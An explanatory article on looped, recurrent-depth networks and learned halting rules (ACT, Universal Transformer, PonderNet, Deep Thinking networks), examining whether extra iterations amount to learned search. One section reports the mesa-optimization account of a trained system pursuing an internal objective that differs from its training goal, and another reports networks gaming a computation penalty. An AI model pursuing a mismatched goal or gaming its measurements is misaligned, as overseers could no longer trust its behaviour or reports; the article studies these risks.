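# Recurrent-depth and adaptive-computation networks: do extra iterations amount to learned search?

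## Networks that repeat a block of layers, and what would count as search

A recurrent-depth network is a neural network that applies the same block of layers to an input several times, whereas most neural networks pass the input once through a fixed stack of layers. Repeating the block, or looping, lets a user give the network more computation after training. Nobody programs what the extra iterations should do, so the network must learn any use of them in training. Researchers have built such networks to solve mazes, chess puzzles and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and since 2025 some language models with billions of parameters have also worked this way. Several of these networks solve harder problems when they run for longer, and some researchers have concluded that training taught them to search. Others find that the networks use simpler procedures. Correct answers alone cannot show which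 view is right, because very different procedures can produce the same answer.

### The basic network

A layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds the results, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the output to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the network's outputs come close to the right answers. Depth is the number of layers an input passes through. In an ordinary, or feed-forward, network, each layer has its own weights, so the depth stays at whatever the designer chose.

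Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, write the looped alternative as

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x)))

Here x is the problem, p is an input map that turns x into an array of numbers, r is the repeated block, and h is an output map that turns the final array into an answer. The exponent m is the number of iterations, so r^2 means applying r twice. The latent state is the array passed from one iteration to the next. It must keep the same shape so that the block can take its own output as input. The designer fixes m during training and can raise it afterwards.

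Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, trained networks to compute prefix sums. Given a string of bits, the network outputs at each position a 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and a 0 if it is even, so 1, 0, 0, 1 becomes 1, 1, 1, 0. Their recurrent network has one layer for p, four layers in the block r and three layers for h. With 10 iterations, an input passes through 1 + 10 × 4 + 3 = 44 layers. This total is the effective depth, which counts a repeated layer each time the network uses it. Each further iteration adds four. The recurrent network stores only eight distinct layers, whereas a feed-forward network of the same depth stores 44. The two kinds of network in their experiments were otherwise identical during training.

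The same calculation applies to looped transformers, which reuse some or all of the layers of a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) compares a four-layer block iterated eight times with an ordinary 32-layer transformer. Both perform 32 layer evaluations, but the looped model has 3.22 million weights and the ordinary one has 25.72 million.

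Depth matters on prefix sums because each layer in the network of Schwarzschild and colleagues lets a position read only itself and its two neighbours, so information moves one place per layer. The last bit of a 100-bit answer depends on the first input bit, 99 places away. With 44 layers, that input bit cannot affect the last output bit, so the network's answer there is no better than a guess. Running 24 iterations gives 100 layers, enough for the input bit to affect the last output bit, but this doesn't guarantee that the network uses it correctly.

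### Recurrence over a sequence, and chains of thought

A classical recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and applies the same weights at each item, so a 32-bit string gets 32 steps. Bansal and colleagues point out that the amount of computation therefore depends on the length of the input, and a short but difficult problem gets few steps. A recurrent-depth network has access to the whole problem from the first iteration, and the number of iterations, m, can take any value. The game-playing agent in *An investigation of model-free planning* (Guez et al., 2019) combines both kinds of recurrence. It carries a memory from one move of the game to the next and also repeats its network N times within each move.

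Language models can also take more steps by using a chain of thought, in which they write out intermediate reasoning as text before answering. Each word becomes part of the input for another pass through the entire network. A model asked to follow pointers from 3 might write "11, 6, 2" and then answer "9". A looped network would go through the same stages, if it goes through them at all, inside its latent state. Sesodia and colleagues count this as an advantage, since the network never has to compress its intermediate results into words. It is a disadvantage for a person who wants to check the reasoning, because they can't read an array of several hundred numbers the way they read text, at least without special tools. Sesodia and colleagues also cite a proof by Saunshi and colleagues that each loop can simulate one step of a chain of thought. The proof shows that some setting of the weights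 could do this, but training may well arrive at a different one.

### Why the looped network is a middle case

At one extreme, designers build a planning algorithm into the network. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) describes a network containing a module that performs value iteration, a standard method that computes how good each position is by repeatedly updating its value from the best position reachable next. Training can shape the rewards and moves the module plans over, but the designers prescribed the procedure. If such a network plans, that is no evidence about what training can produce unaided.

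A feed-forward network is at the other extreme. It might learn some bounded form of search within its layers, but an experimenter cannot run it for more steps to see whether the search continues. A looped network can be run for more steps but has no built-in search procedure. Guez and colleagues chose their architecture for these reasons. They avoided strong biases towards any particular planning algorithm and relied on ordinary training to "discover the capacity to plan".

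Even in the middle position, the design favours some algorithms over others. A block that runs many times has to be useful every time, which favours solutions made of one repeated operation. A convolutional block, like the one in the prefix-sum network, passes information only between neighbours, which favours methods that spread outwards from a point. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, argue that sharing weights changes which algorithm training selects, even where the architecture could express several. So if a looped network turns out to search, training produced that search with some help from the design.

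### Search, and why it matters whether training produces it

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the definition that connects these networks to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. It defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the searching. When training produces a network that is itself an optimizer, the paper calls the network a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below", because the training process above it is also an optimizer.

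They see two dangers. Programmers could unintentionally build a powerful optimization process, and the objective inside it could differ from the one used in training. They call the problem of eliminating this mismatch inner alignment. Their example is an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It could learn to look for doors or for red things, and its training score would be the same either way. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had learned to look for red things would navigate competently to the furniture.

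Their account also gives reasons to look at looped networks in particular. Room for long computations, memory for intermediate results and pressure towards compact solutions should all make learned search likelier, and they name recurrence and weight sharing among the sources. A penalty on computing time should work against it, which is relevant to networks whose training charges them for each iteration. A toy model sketches why varied problems matter. Suppose training can spend a total effort P on N problem instances that each need a different solution. Let x be the effort that the network itself can apply to an instance when it runs, and f(x) the training effort needed to build that ability. Each instance then receives

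(P − f(x)) / N + x

In Hubinger and colleagues' model, f(x) is the optimisation needed in training to build x units of internal search, and N is the number of task instances. If f rises ever more steeply, the total optimisation applied to each instance is largest where f′(x) = N, so training should keep adding internal search until one more unit takes N units of optimisation to build. Memorising the routes through ten mazes takes less optimisation than learning how to find them, but with fifty thousand mazes it takes more. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes questionable simplifications.

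Critics have called the definition too strict, because human brains may contain no explicit objective of the required kind. They have also called it too narrow as an account of the danger, because a small network can learn the wrong goal without any search. Hubinger conceded in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP that optimization is "notoriously difficult to define" and mentioned rival approaches, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which attributes goals to a system where doing so helps to predict its behaviour. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a looser test for planning in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. An agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them guide its actions, but it need not contain a separate model of its world. To judge a looped network, it is enough to use what these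 definitions share, which is that search means generating candidate solutions, evaluating them, and choosing or revising based on the result.

### What else a loop can do

Suppose the task is to find two of the numbers 3, 5 and 8 that add up to 11. A loop that searches might try 3 + 5, get 8, reject the pair, then try 3 + 8 and keep it. It could also evaluate all three pairs at once. Either way, it considers some wrong candidates and rejects them because of their scores.

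In a four-by-four Sudoku, each row and column must contain each of the digits 1 to 4 once. Suppose a row reads 1, 3, blank, blank, and the column through the third cell already holds a 2. The third cell must therefore be 4, and on the next iteration the fourth must be 2. The loop has eliminated impossible options by a local rule, without producing a wrong solution that it had to reject. Filling in the dead ends of a maze until only the route remains works in the same way.

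A loop may also follow a single chain of pointers. In the task that Sesodia and colleagues use, the network sees a shuffled list of links between 16 numbered nodes and must output the node it reaches after a given number of hops. From node 3, for example, four hops lead through 11, 6 and 2 to 9. The task requires sequential work because each hop depends on the one before, but the network never has to choose between paths because every node has exactly one successor.

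A loop can instead settle towards a fixed point, a latent state that another iteration leaves unchanged. Suppose the latent state is one number and the block halves it and adds 3. Starting from 0, the loop gives 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on towards 6. Starting from 10, it gives 8, 7, 6.5 and also approaches 6. The 3 represents the problem, which enters again at every iteration, an arrangement known as recall. Without recall, the problem would enter only through the starting state, so a loop that reached the same fixed point from every start would lose the problem too.

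The last alternative to search is refining an estimate. For example, you can find the square root of 2 by starting from 1 and repeatedly averaging the current guess with 2 divided by that guess, which gives 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. Each guess is a usable answer, and each iteration improves it with a fixed formula, without comparing candidates. The guesses also approach a fixed point, so this category overlaps with convergence to a fixed point. A search can also end at a fixed point if it finds its answer and then holds it, so a settled latent state neither establishes search nor rules it out.

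### Three questions, and the evidence for an answer

The first test of any looped network is whether it extrapolates, meaning that more iterations let it solve larger or harder instances than any in its training set. The prefix-sum networks did this to a useful degree. They were trained on 32-bit strings and solved somewhat longer ones. Extrapolation suggests that the block has learned a step that is useful to repeat, but it does not show what that step is.

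As the loop runs, the latent state may approach a fixed point or fall into a limit cycle, a set of states that it visits repeatedly. For example, the rule "subtract from 6" sends 2 to 4 and 4 back to 2. The state may also drift away until the network loses an answer it had already found, which Bansal and colleagues call overthinking. They track the state's path by measuring how much it changes from one iteration to the next. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, found that in the models they studied, extrapolation to harder problems correlated strongly with path independence, the tendency to reach the same long-run behaviour from any starting state.

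The hardest of the three questions is which procedure the loop carries out, and some kinds of evidence for an answer are stronger than others. Matching final outputs is the weakest kind, because different procedures can produce the same outputs, as prefix sums again show. One method moves along the string and computes one position per step. Another combines each position with its left neighbour, then with the result two places to the left, then four, and so on, doubling the stretch covered each time. On 32 bits, the first method takes 31 steps and the second takes five, but their answers are identical. The hop task has a similar problem because its 16 nodes form a closed circle, so twelve hops forward end at the same node as four hops back.

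Comparing intermediate states is a better way to tell the methods apart. After three steps, the marching method has the first four positions right and the doubling method has the first eight. An experimenter can check this by stopping the loop early and applying the output map to the unfinished state, a technique known in language-model research as the logit lens. When Schwarzschild and colleagues examined their network this way, the early bits settled first and the last ones only at the end. Both methods would produce that order, so the test has to be how quickly the correct positions spread. In this network, the design already rules out doubling over long distances, because each four-layer iteration moves information only four places.

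Intermediate states have to come from iterations in which the network is still computing its answer. Zhang and colleagues show that once a loop has reached a fixed point, skipping iterations changes nothing and successive iterations look alike, whatever the network did earlier. They trained 64 small looped transformers whose success on longer inputs ranged from none to complete. In all 50 that had solved enough examples to test, skipping one iteration left every solved example solved. This kind of test cannot distinguish a network that ran an algorithm and then reached a fixed point from one that never had distinct steps.

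A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read some quantity, such as the current node, from the numbers in a network's latent state. It needs a control because it may compute the quantity itself. Sesodia and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a probe fitted to shuffled labels, and Bush and colleagues compare their probes with ones that see only the game board. Even an accurate probe shows only that the information is present. In the looped transformers of Sesodia and colleagues, probes could still read a node for about two iterations after the walk had passed it, although the network's output map had already stopped writing it.

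Interventions give the strongest evidence because the experimenter changes the state and observes what follows. In activation patching, the experimenter copies the latent state from one run into another and lets the remaining iterations finish. Sesodia and colleagues give the example of a walk that starts at node 3 and should end at 9. After the second iteration, they insert the state from a walk over the same links that started at node 0, and the network finishes that second walk and answers 7. This shows that the network uses the state as its current position, but not how it finds the next node. To demonstrate search, the experimenter would also have to show that the network rejects candidates because of how it evaluated them. Bush and colleagues therefore require more than a successful intervention in their study of a Sokoban agent. They first probe for the parts of a plan, then look for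 signs that the agent evaluates and repairs its plans, and finally alter the plans to see whether its moves change. The evidence for the second step is qualitative, which makes it the easiest of the three to dispute.

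## Learning when to stop: Adaptive Computation Time, Universal Transformers and PonderNet

Every looped network needs a halting rule, which sets how many iterations an input gets. The designer can fix the number in advance, but in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) had the network learn how many iterations to use for each input. This saves computation on easy inputs and lets experimenters measure how the number of iterations changes with difficulty. If the number rises in line with the steps a known algorithm would need, that looks like evidence about what the loop does. The strength of that evidence depends on what makes the network stop, and difficulty is only one factor.

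### Adaptive Computation Time

According to *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt* (2024), Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a halting unit in 2012, before Graves's method, Adaptive Computation Time (ACT). Schmidhuber's unit stopped the network when its activation crossed a threshold, but training gave it no signal about whether it had stopped too early or too late. ACT supplies that signal.

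Graves worked with classical recurrent networks, and ACT lets such a network run several iterations on one item of its sequence before it reads the next. The item enters again at each iteration, so the network has recall, and a flag marks the first iteration so that a repeated item looks different from repeated computation. After iteration n the network computes a halting value:

h_n = σ(W·s_n + b)

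Here s_n is the latent state, W and b are learned weights, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The network adds up the halting values and stops once the total reaches 1 − ε. Graves set ε to 0.01. A sigmoid value never quite reaches 1, so without ε every item would need at least two iterations.

Suppose the halting values for one item are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. The running total is 0.1, then 0.4, then 1.1, so the network stops after the third iteration. Its output is a weighted average over all three iterations. The first two weights are the halting values, 0.1 and 0.3, and the last is the remainder, 0.6, which brings the total to 1. If the three iterations produce outputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, the final output is 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.68. The network averages its latent states with the same weights and carries the average forward to the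 next item.

Graves expected an unconstrained network to run for as long as it could on every item, so ACT penalises computation. The ponder cost of an item is the number of iterations plus the remainder, or 3 + 0.6 = 3.6 in the example. Training minimises the prediction error plus τ times the ponder cost, where τ is a time penalty that the designer chooses.

Raising the first halting value from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the weight of the third and last iteration from 0.6 to 0.5 and the ponder cost from 3.6 to 3.5. Raising a halting value therefore moves weight from the last iteration to the one that produced the value. Training raises the value unless this shift would increase the error by more than τ per unit of weight, so in effect it compares each intermediate output with the final one.

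This comparison fails where the number of iterations changes. If the first halting value rises to 0.68, the total after two iterations is 0.98, so the network still runs a third and the ponder cost is 3.02. At 0.69 the total reaches 0.99, the network stops after two iterations, and the cost drops to 2.31. The cost has no slope at such a jump, so Graves ignored the jumps and treated the number of iterations as constant when computing the direction in which to adjust the weights. Training therefore reduces the remainder without directly accounting for the benefit of running one iteration fewer.

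### What Graves's networks did with the extra time

In Graves's parity task, a network receives 64 numbers at once. Between 1 and 64 of them are 1 or −1, the rest are 0, and the network must output whether the number of ones is odd. A small recurrent network without ACT, which makes a single pass over the vector, got almost 40% of examples wrong, compared with 50% for guessing. With ACT and a time penalty of 0.03 or less, the average error fell below 5%. In networks with intermediate penalties, the number of iterations grew roughly linearly with the number of non-zero entries.

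Addition gave the closest match to a known algorithm. The task was to keep a running total of up to five numbers, each with up to five digits, and every ACT network solved it. The number of iterations rose about linearly with the number of digits, and in the networks with the highest time penalties it rose by about one per digit, which is what efficient long addition requires.

Results on the other tasks were more mixed. On the logic task, some networks used more than ten iterations to evaluate a single gate, the easiest input, but fewer on inputs with several gates. On sorting, ACT cut the error from about 12% to about 6%, but the best networks needed roughly nine times as much computation.

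Graves also trained networks to predict the next character of Wikipedia text. ACT hardly changed their accuracy, but the networks used more iterations at spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops. They did not use extra iterations on random ID numbers, even though those characters are unpredictable. More computation cannot improve a guess about a random digit, so training does not encourage it. The halting unit responds to whether another iteration is likely to help, which can differ from how hard the character is to predict.

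### The Universal Transformer

*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) applied ACT to the transformer. A transformer keeps one vector for each position in its input, typically a word or part of a word, and uses an operation called attention to update each vector with information from the others. The Universal Transformer applies one layer repeatedly, and at each iteration it adds a signal to each vector that encodes the position and the iteration number. A halting unit runs separately at each position. When a position halts, the network copies its vector forward unchanged while the other positions continue, until all have halted or the loop reaches a maximum number of iterations.

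Dehghani and colleagues tested the Universal Transformer on bAbI, a set of 20 question-answering tasks about short stories, such as working out where an object is after several people have moved it. With 10,000 training examples per task and one model for all 20, an ordinary transformer had an average error of 22.1% and failed 12 tasks (error above 5%). The Universal Transformer with a fixed number of iterations had an error of 0.47% and failed none. Dynamic halting reduced the error to 0.29%. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from repeating the layer, which left little error for the halting rule to remove.

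The halting rule did respond to the task. Positions ran for an average of 2.3 iterations when the answer depended on one fact in the story, 3.1 when it depended on two, and 3.8 when it depended on three. Dehghani and colleagues interpreted this as the model adjusting its iterations to the number of facts. However, the number of iterations varied widely around each average (±2.2 for three facts), and the three-fact stories were also much longer. Many positions in those stories halted after one or two iterations, which suggests that the model learned to skip irrelevant sentences.

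For algorithmic tasks, Dehghani and colleagues trained on strings of 40 digits and tested on strings of 400. The Universal Transformer copied 35% of the long strings without a mistake and reversed 46%, compared with 3% and 6% for an ordinary transformer. On addition, it got 2% entirely right and the ordinary transformer got none. These were large gains at the time but far from reliable extrapolation. An earlier network called the Neural GPU had solved all three tasks perfectly using a special training curriculum. Dehghani and colleagues do not give separate figures for a version with halting on these tasks, so the gains cannot be credited to the halting rule.

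Dehghani and colleagues made a more direct comparison on LAMBADA, a test that asks for the missing last word of a passage. Their model with dynamic halting averaged 8.2 iterations, so they also trained models fixed at eight and nine iterations. Perplexity, which is lower when a model gives the right word a higher probability, was 142 with dynamic halting, 202 with eight iterations and 239 with nine. Accuracy barely differed, at 19%, 18% and 17%. They suggested that dynamic halting acts as a regulariser, discouraging the model from fitting accidents of its training data.

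### PonderNet

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, kept the halting unit and changed what its numbers mean. In PonderNet the halting value λ_n is the probability of stopping at iteration n, given that the network has not stopped already. To stop at iteration n, the network must continue through all the earlier ones, so the overall probability of stopping there is

p_n = λ_n × (1 − λ_1) × (1 − λ_2) × … × (1 − λ_{n−1})

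The same halting values as before now give different weights.

| Iteration | Halting value | ACT weight | PonderNet probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.441 |
| later | – | 0 | 0.189 |

The remaining 0.189 is the probability that the network runs beyond the third iteration. During training, PonderNet keeps iterating until the probabilities add up to more than 0.95. In use, it stops at random after each iteration with probability λ_n and outputs the prediction from that iteration alone.

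Training minimises

Σ p_n × L(y, ŷ_n) + β × KL(p ‖ g)

In the first term, y is the correct answer, ŷ_n is the prediction after iteration n, and L measures the error between them. The sum is the expected error, given the probability of stopping at each iteration. ACT averages the predictions and then measures the error, while PonderNet measures the error of each prediction and then averages the errors. Suppose the correct answer is 1 and two equally weighted iterations output 3 and −1. Their average is 1, so the error under ACT is zero, although neither output was right. Under PonderNet, with squared error, the error is 4 at each iteration. PonderNet therefore trains the network to give a usable answer at every iteration where it might stop.

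The second term compares the stopping probabilities p_n with a geometric distribution g_n = λ_p(1 − λ_p)^(n−1), which has a constant chance λ_p of stopping at each iteration and a mean of 1/λ_p iterations. The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the sum of p_n × log(p_n / g_n), which is zero when the two distributions match. This term discourages the network from running much longer than the designer expected and from putting all its probability on one stopping point, so training continues to try different depths. The designer sets β, the weight on this term.

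PonderNet removes the bias in ACT's training because its loss has no jumps. ACT's gradient treats the number of iterations as a constant, so the penalty on computation affects the halting values only through the remainder. In PonderNet the expected number of iterations is the sum of n × p_n, which changes smoothly with each halting value. Raising λ_2 makes stopping at the second iteration more likely and stopping later less likely, and the gradient includes both effects. Training still approximates the sum by cutting it off after a finite number of iterations, but Banino and colleagues note that the estimate improves as the cut-off increases.

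Graves had considered this same probability formula and rejected it, because networks trained to minimise the expected number of iterations learned to lower that number without running fewer iterations. A network could set its first halting value to 0.98, just under the threshold, keep the next eight at 0, and stop at the tenth iteration. Its expected count would be 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although it had run ten iterations. The tenth output would have a weight of only 0.02 in the average, but the network could make its values large enough to dominate the average. This works only when the outputs are averaged. PonderNet scores each prediction separately, so the first prediction's error would have a weight of 0.98 however large the values in the tenth output were.

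Banino and colleagues repeated the parity task with the same kind of small recurrent network. PonderNet was more accurate than ACT and settled at about three iterations, even when the prior's average was ten. PonderNet failed only when λ_p was 0.9, which sets the prior's average to roughly one iteration. ACT solved the task for only a few values of τ, and its results varied greatly with the random starting weights.

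They then tested extrapolation by training the networks on 96-entry vectors with 1 to 48 non-zero entries and testing them on vectors with 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost perfect, while ACT did no better than chance. PonderNet also ran for about five iterations on the test vectors, nearly twice as many as on the original task, without being explicitly programmed to.

On bAbI, PonderNet's average error was 0.15%, against 0.29% for the Universal Transformer, a difference well within the spread between runs. But PonderNet needed far less computation. Banino and colleagues counted 1,658 steps to solve the 20 tasks, against 10,161 for the Universal Transformer with ACT.

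### Do harder inputs get more iterations?

The parity and bAbI results suggest that a learned halting rule gives more iterations to harder inputs. Moosa, Lohit and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* that nobody can check this on ordinary text, because nobody knows how hard each word is to predict. They tested it instead on tasks with adjustable difficulty. MANO asks for the value of an arithmetic expression modulo 23, with each operator written before its operands. For example, "+ 5 × 4 6" means 5 + 24 = 29, which is 6 modulo 23. BREVO gives a dependency graph and asks for everything that one node depends on. They measured difficulty by the number of operators in MANO and the number of nodes in BREVO.

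Their looped transformers halt separately at each token, the unit of text that a language model processes, and a penalty like PonderNet's encourages them to stop early. One version, ANIRA-E, sets the number of iterations before the loop begins. The other, ANIRA-O, decides after each iteration whether to continue. In both, the average number of iterations rose with the number of operators and nodes, although the networks were never given those numbers in training. On a third set of tasks, taken from 23 standard algorithms such as sorting and shortest paths, the average also rose with input size. But accuracy fell sharply at sizes missing from the training set, including sizes between two that were present, even though the networks ran for longer on these inputs.

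Moosa and colleagues then added both halting mechanisms to a language model that repeats a block of layers up to eight times, and tested it on school mathematics questions. The questions came in a basic version and versions with one or two extra clauses. ANIRA-O's accuracy fell from 43.7% on the basic questions to 23.0% with one extra clause and 5.1% with two. It averaged 4.11, 4.11 and 4.00 iterations per answer token, respectively. ANIRA-E used about six on all three versions. In their slides, Moosa and colleagues conclude that the allocation of iterations "is not correlated with task complexity" here.

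This has at least two possible explanations, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. The extra clauses may make the whole answer harder without making any single token harder, so a rule that works token by token would detect no added difficulty. Or the model may fail on the longer questions for reasons that more iterations wouldn't fix, as with Graves's networks and the ID numbers.

Results on larger samples of text are also mixed. In *AdaPonderLM*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters that can run up to four iterations per token. After each iteration, a small network called a gate determines whether the token stops. They report savings of about 10%, but their tables show that the whole model's computation fell from 4 times that of an ordinary pass to between 3.7 and 3.8 times, a saving of 5% to 7.5%. They measured difficulty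 by negative log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gave the correct next token a lower probability. The tokens that stopped at the fourth iteration were the hardest, with an average of about 2.5, and those that stopped at the second were the easiest, with about 1.0. Tokens that stopped at the first iteration were harder than those that stopped at the second, so difficulty did not rise steadily with the number of iterations.

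The gates were effective at selecting which tokens to stop: for the same total computation, they gave lower prediction error than rules that stopped tokens at fixed rates regardless of content. But the designers largely set how much computation to remove, through a penalty on the smallest tenth of the gate values. Without that part of the penalty, the gates tended to stop every token or none.

### How training sets the number of iterations

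In PonderNet and its successors, the halting probabilities determine both when the network stops and how strongly training corrects the prediction at each iteration, since training weights each error by p_n. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, separated these two roles. They trained looped transformers on MANO expressions with up to ten operations, using at most six iterations of a four-layer block. Some networks had learned gates. Others had none, and training weighted their errors at the six iterations by fixed numbers, starting with 0.3 and 0.21. After training, the researchers made the networks without gates stop when the score for the most likely answer exceeded the score for the runner-up by a chosen margin.

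The networks without a gate did better, needing 1.38 iterations on average to reach 95% accuracy, against 2.80 for networks with a simple gate and 3.58 for those with a more complex one. They reached 99% with 1.55 iterations, while the gated networks trained with the same prior never did. The gated networks' problem was in the loop. In one pair of networks that Popescu and colleagues timed, the gated one was right on only 76.1% of expressions even after all six iterations, while the other was right on all of them. A fresh gate trained on the frozen latent states of a gated network did no better than the original, but one trained on the frozen states of an ungated network worked well.

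The gated networks did assign later stops to harder expressions, so a network can have a halting rule that tracks difficulty and still have a worse loop. The ungated networks also ordered the expressions by difficulty, although their training did not favor stopping at any particular iteration. At each iteration, they were less confident in their answers to expressions with more operations, and the ordering was almost perfect. Spending longer on harder inputs may therefore need no learned policy, because stopping at a fixed level of confidence produces the same behavior if confidence builds more slowly on harder problems.

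The advantage was much smaller on Ouro, a looped language model with a gate learned during its original training. Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with simple rules based on confidence or how far the latent state had moved, across two model sizes and six benchmarks. The rules were more accurate in five of the twelve comparisons and used fewer iterations in seven, but they did both in only three. Several of the differences were small.

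The number of iterations also depends on choices unrelated to the problem. In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) trained a Universal Transformer with ACT on very hard Sudoku puzzles, allowing up to 18 iterations and adding learned vectors, called memory tokens, as a scratchpad. With the usual starting weights, every halting value is about 0.5, so each position initially stops after two iterations. Only four of ten such runs with memory tokens learned to run long enough to solve a useful share of the puzzles. Graves had recommended even higher initial halting values to prevent very long computations early in training. Sapunov instead started them near 0.05, so the network began at full depth and learned to stop sooner. All nine runs with 8, 16 or 32 memory tokens then solved between 54% and 58% of the puzzles.

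With no time penalty, the networks with 16 memory tokens ran for 17.1 iterations on average and solved 56.9% of the puzzles. When Sapunov gradually introduced a small penalty during training, they ran for 11.4 iterations and solved 57.0%. In single runs under the penalty, raising the number of memory tokens from 8 to 32 reduced the average from 11.6 iterations to 10.3 at about the same accuracy. Because the puzzles were the same throughout, these counts don't measure how many steps Sudoku requires.

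### From the number of iterations to the procedure

A low iteration count can still rule out some procedures. An average input in the original parity task has about 32 non-zero entries, and PonderNet took about three iterations. A procedure that handled one entry per iteration would need roughly ten times as many. One of the ungated networks of Popescu and colleagues solved its arithmetic expressions in 1.26 iterations on average, so its block must carry out several operations per pass. Graves had similarly guessed that, on parity, networks under a high time penalty compute the parity of larger chunks at each iteration and then combine them.

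An iteration count that grows with the size of the problem is weaker evidence. One iteration per digit is consistent with long addition, but also with any routine that takes a fixed time per digit. The networks of Moosa and colleagues show that the count can grow even when the answers are wrong. PonderNet's extrapolation on parity is more convincing because the network answered correctly on inputs longer than any in training. But it might still have combined the parities of chunks or kept a running count of ones, and both would take longer on longer inputs.

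Moosa and colleagues came closest to linking halting with a particular procedure. On BREVO, they used a regression to predict the number of iterations at each answer token from features of the graph and the state of a standard graph-exploration algorithm. For ANIRA-E, the number of links leaving a node had the largest coefficient, 0.13, and the depth of the exploration had a coefficient near zero. For ANIRA-O, which decides during the loop when to stop, the depth of the exploration had the largest coefficient, 0.30, and the number of nodes waiting to be visited had a coefficient of 0.17. They concluded that ANIRA-O follows the progress of the algorithm. But the number of links also had a coefficient of 0.17 for ANIRA-O, and a correlation with an algorithm's state doesn't establish that the network runs the algorithm.

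Most of these tasks leave little room for search. Parity, addition and arithmetic each have a fixed sequence of correct steps, with no candidates to reject. Sudoku differs because a solver may have to guess and backtrack. Sapunov found that by the tenth iteration the network's attention patterns matched the puzzle's rows, columns and boxes. Search could explain these patterns, but eliminating impossible digits by local rules would explain them equally well.

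A halting unit could in principle do the evaluation in a search. If a loop produced a complete candidate answer at each iteration, and the unit let it continue whenever the candidate was wrong, the network would be generating and testing answers. ACT's training does not require this, since the averaged output can be right when no single output is. PonderNet's training comes closer because it scores every prediction. But a confidence threshold stops a loop about as well as a learned gate does, and confidence can rise as any procedure nears its answer, whether it is searching, eliminating options or refining an estimate.

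To show that a network rejects candidates, an experimenter has to examine the iterations before the network stops. This doesn't require a halting rule. Schwarzschild and colleagues examined these iterations in their prefix-sum networks without one.

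## Deep thinking networks: trained on small problems, tested on large ones

Bansal and colleagues use the name Deep Thinking networks for looped networks like the ones Schwarzschild and colleagues used for prefix sums. These networks can solve problems far larger than those they were trained on. The first versions lost their answers when they ran for too many iterations, and much of the later work tries to prevent that.

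### The three tasks and the network

*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides three sets of problems for training on easy instances and testing on hard ones. The first is the prefix-sum task, where longer strings are harder.

The second task is solving mazes. The input is an image with black walls, white passages, and a red and a green square marking the two ends of the route. The correct output is an image of the same size with a 1 at every pixel on the shortest route and a 0 elsewhere. The program that generates the mazes starts with every cell walled off. It repeatedly moves to a random unvisited neighbouring cell, removing the wall between them, and backtracks when there are no unvisited neighbours. Since it never opens a wall into a cell it has already visited, there are no loops and exactly one route connects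 any two cells. Larger mazes are harder because they have longer routes and more dead ends.

The third set is chess puzzles from the website Lichess, which finds them by analysing games with the chess engine Stockfish. The input shows the position of every piece on the board, and the output marks the squares where the best move starts and ends. Difficulty is measured by a puzzle's rating rather than its size. Lichess rates puzzles as it rates players, adjusting both ratings after every attempt as if the two had played a game. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained on 600,000 puzzles rated below 1,385 and tested on 100,000 rated above that.

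In all three tasks the whole answer must be right, so a single wrong bit or pixel counts as a failure.

The network is convolutional, applying the same weights at every position, so it can take a string or image of any size. It makes one yes-or-no decision per position. *Continuous Thought Machines* (2025) argues that this format makes mazes much easier because the output already has the shape of the maze, whereas the looped network in that work has to give the route step by step. The criticism means that the design of Deep Thinking networks supplies part of the solution, but it doesn't affect whether they extrapolate.

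### What looping adds

On problems of the size used in training, looping makes little difference to accuracy. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) compared looped networks with feed-forward ones of the same effective depth. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, looped networks with 12 million weights classified images almost exactly as well as a 15-layer feed-forward network with 31 million. Looped and feed-forward networks with depths from 8 to 44 layers also performed almost equally when trained and tested on mazes of the same size. Any advantage of looping beyond saving weights would have to appear on problems unlike those in training.

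In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks on 9×9 mazes and tested them on 13×13 mazes. Without extra iterations at test time, looped networks with 44 layers solved 29.7% of the larger mazes, while feed-forward networks of the same depth solved 22.5%. Looped networks trained with 20 iterations, or 84 layers, solved about half of the larger mazes, and over 70% with five more iterations at test time.

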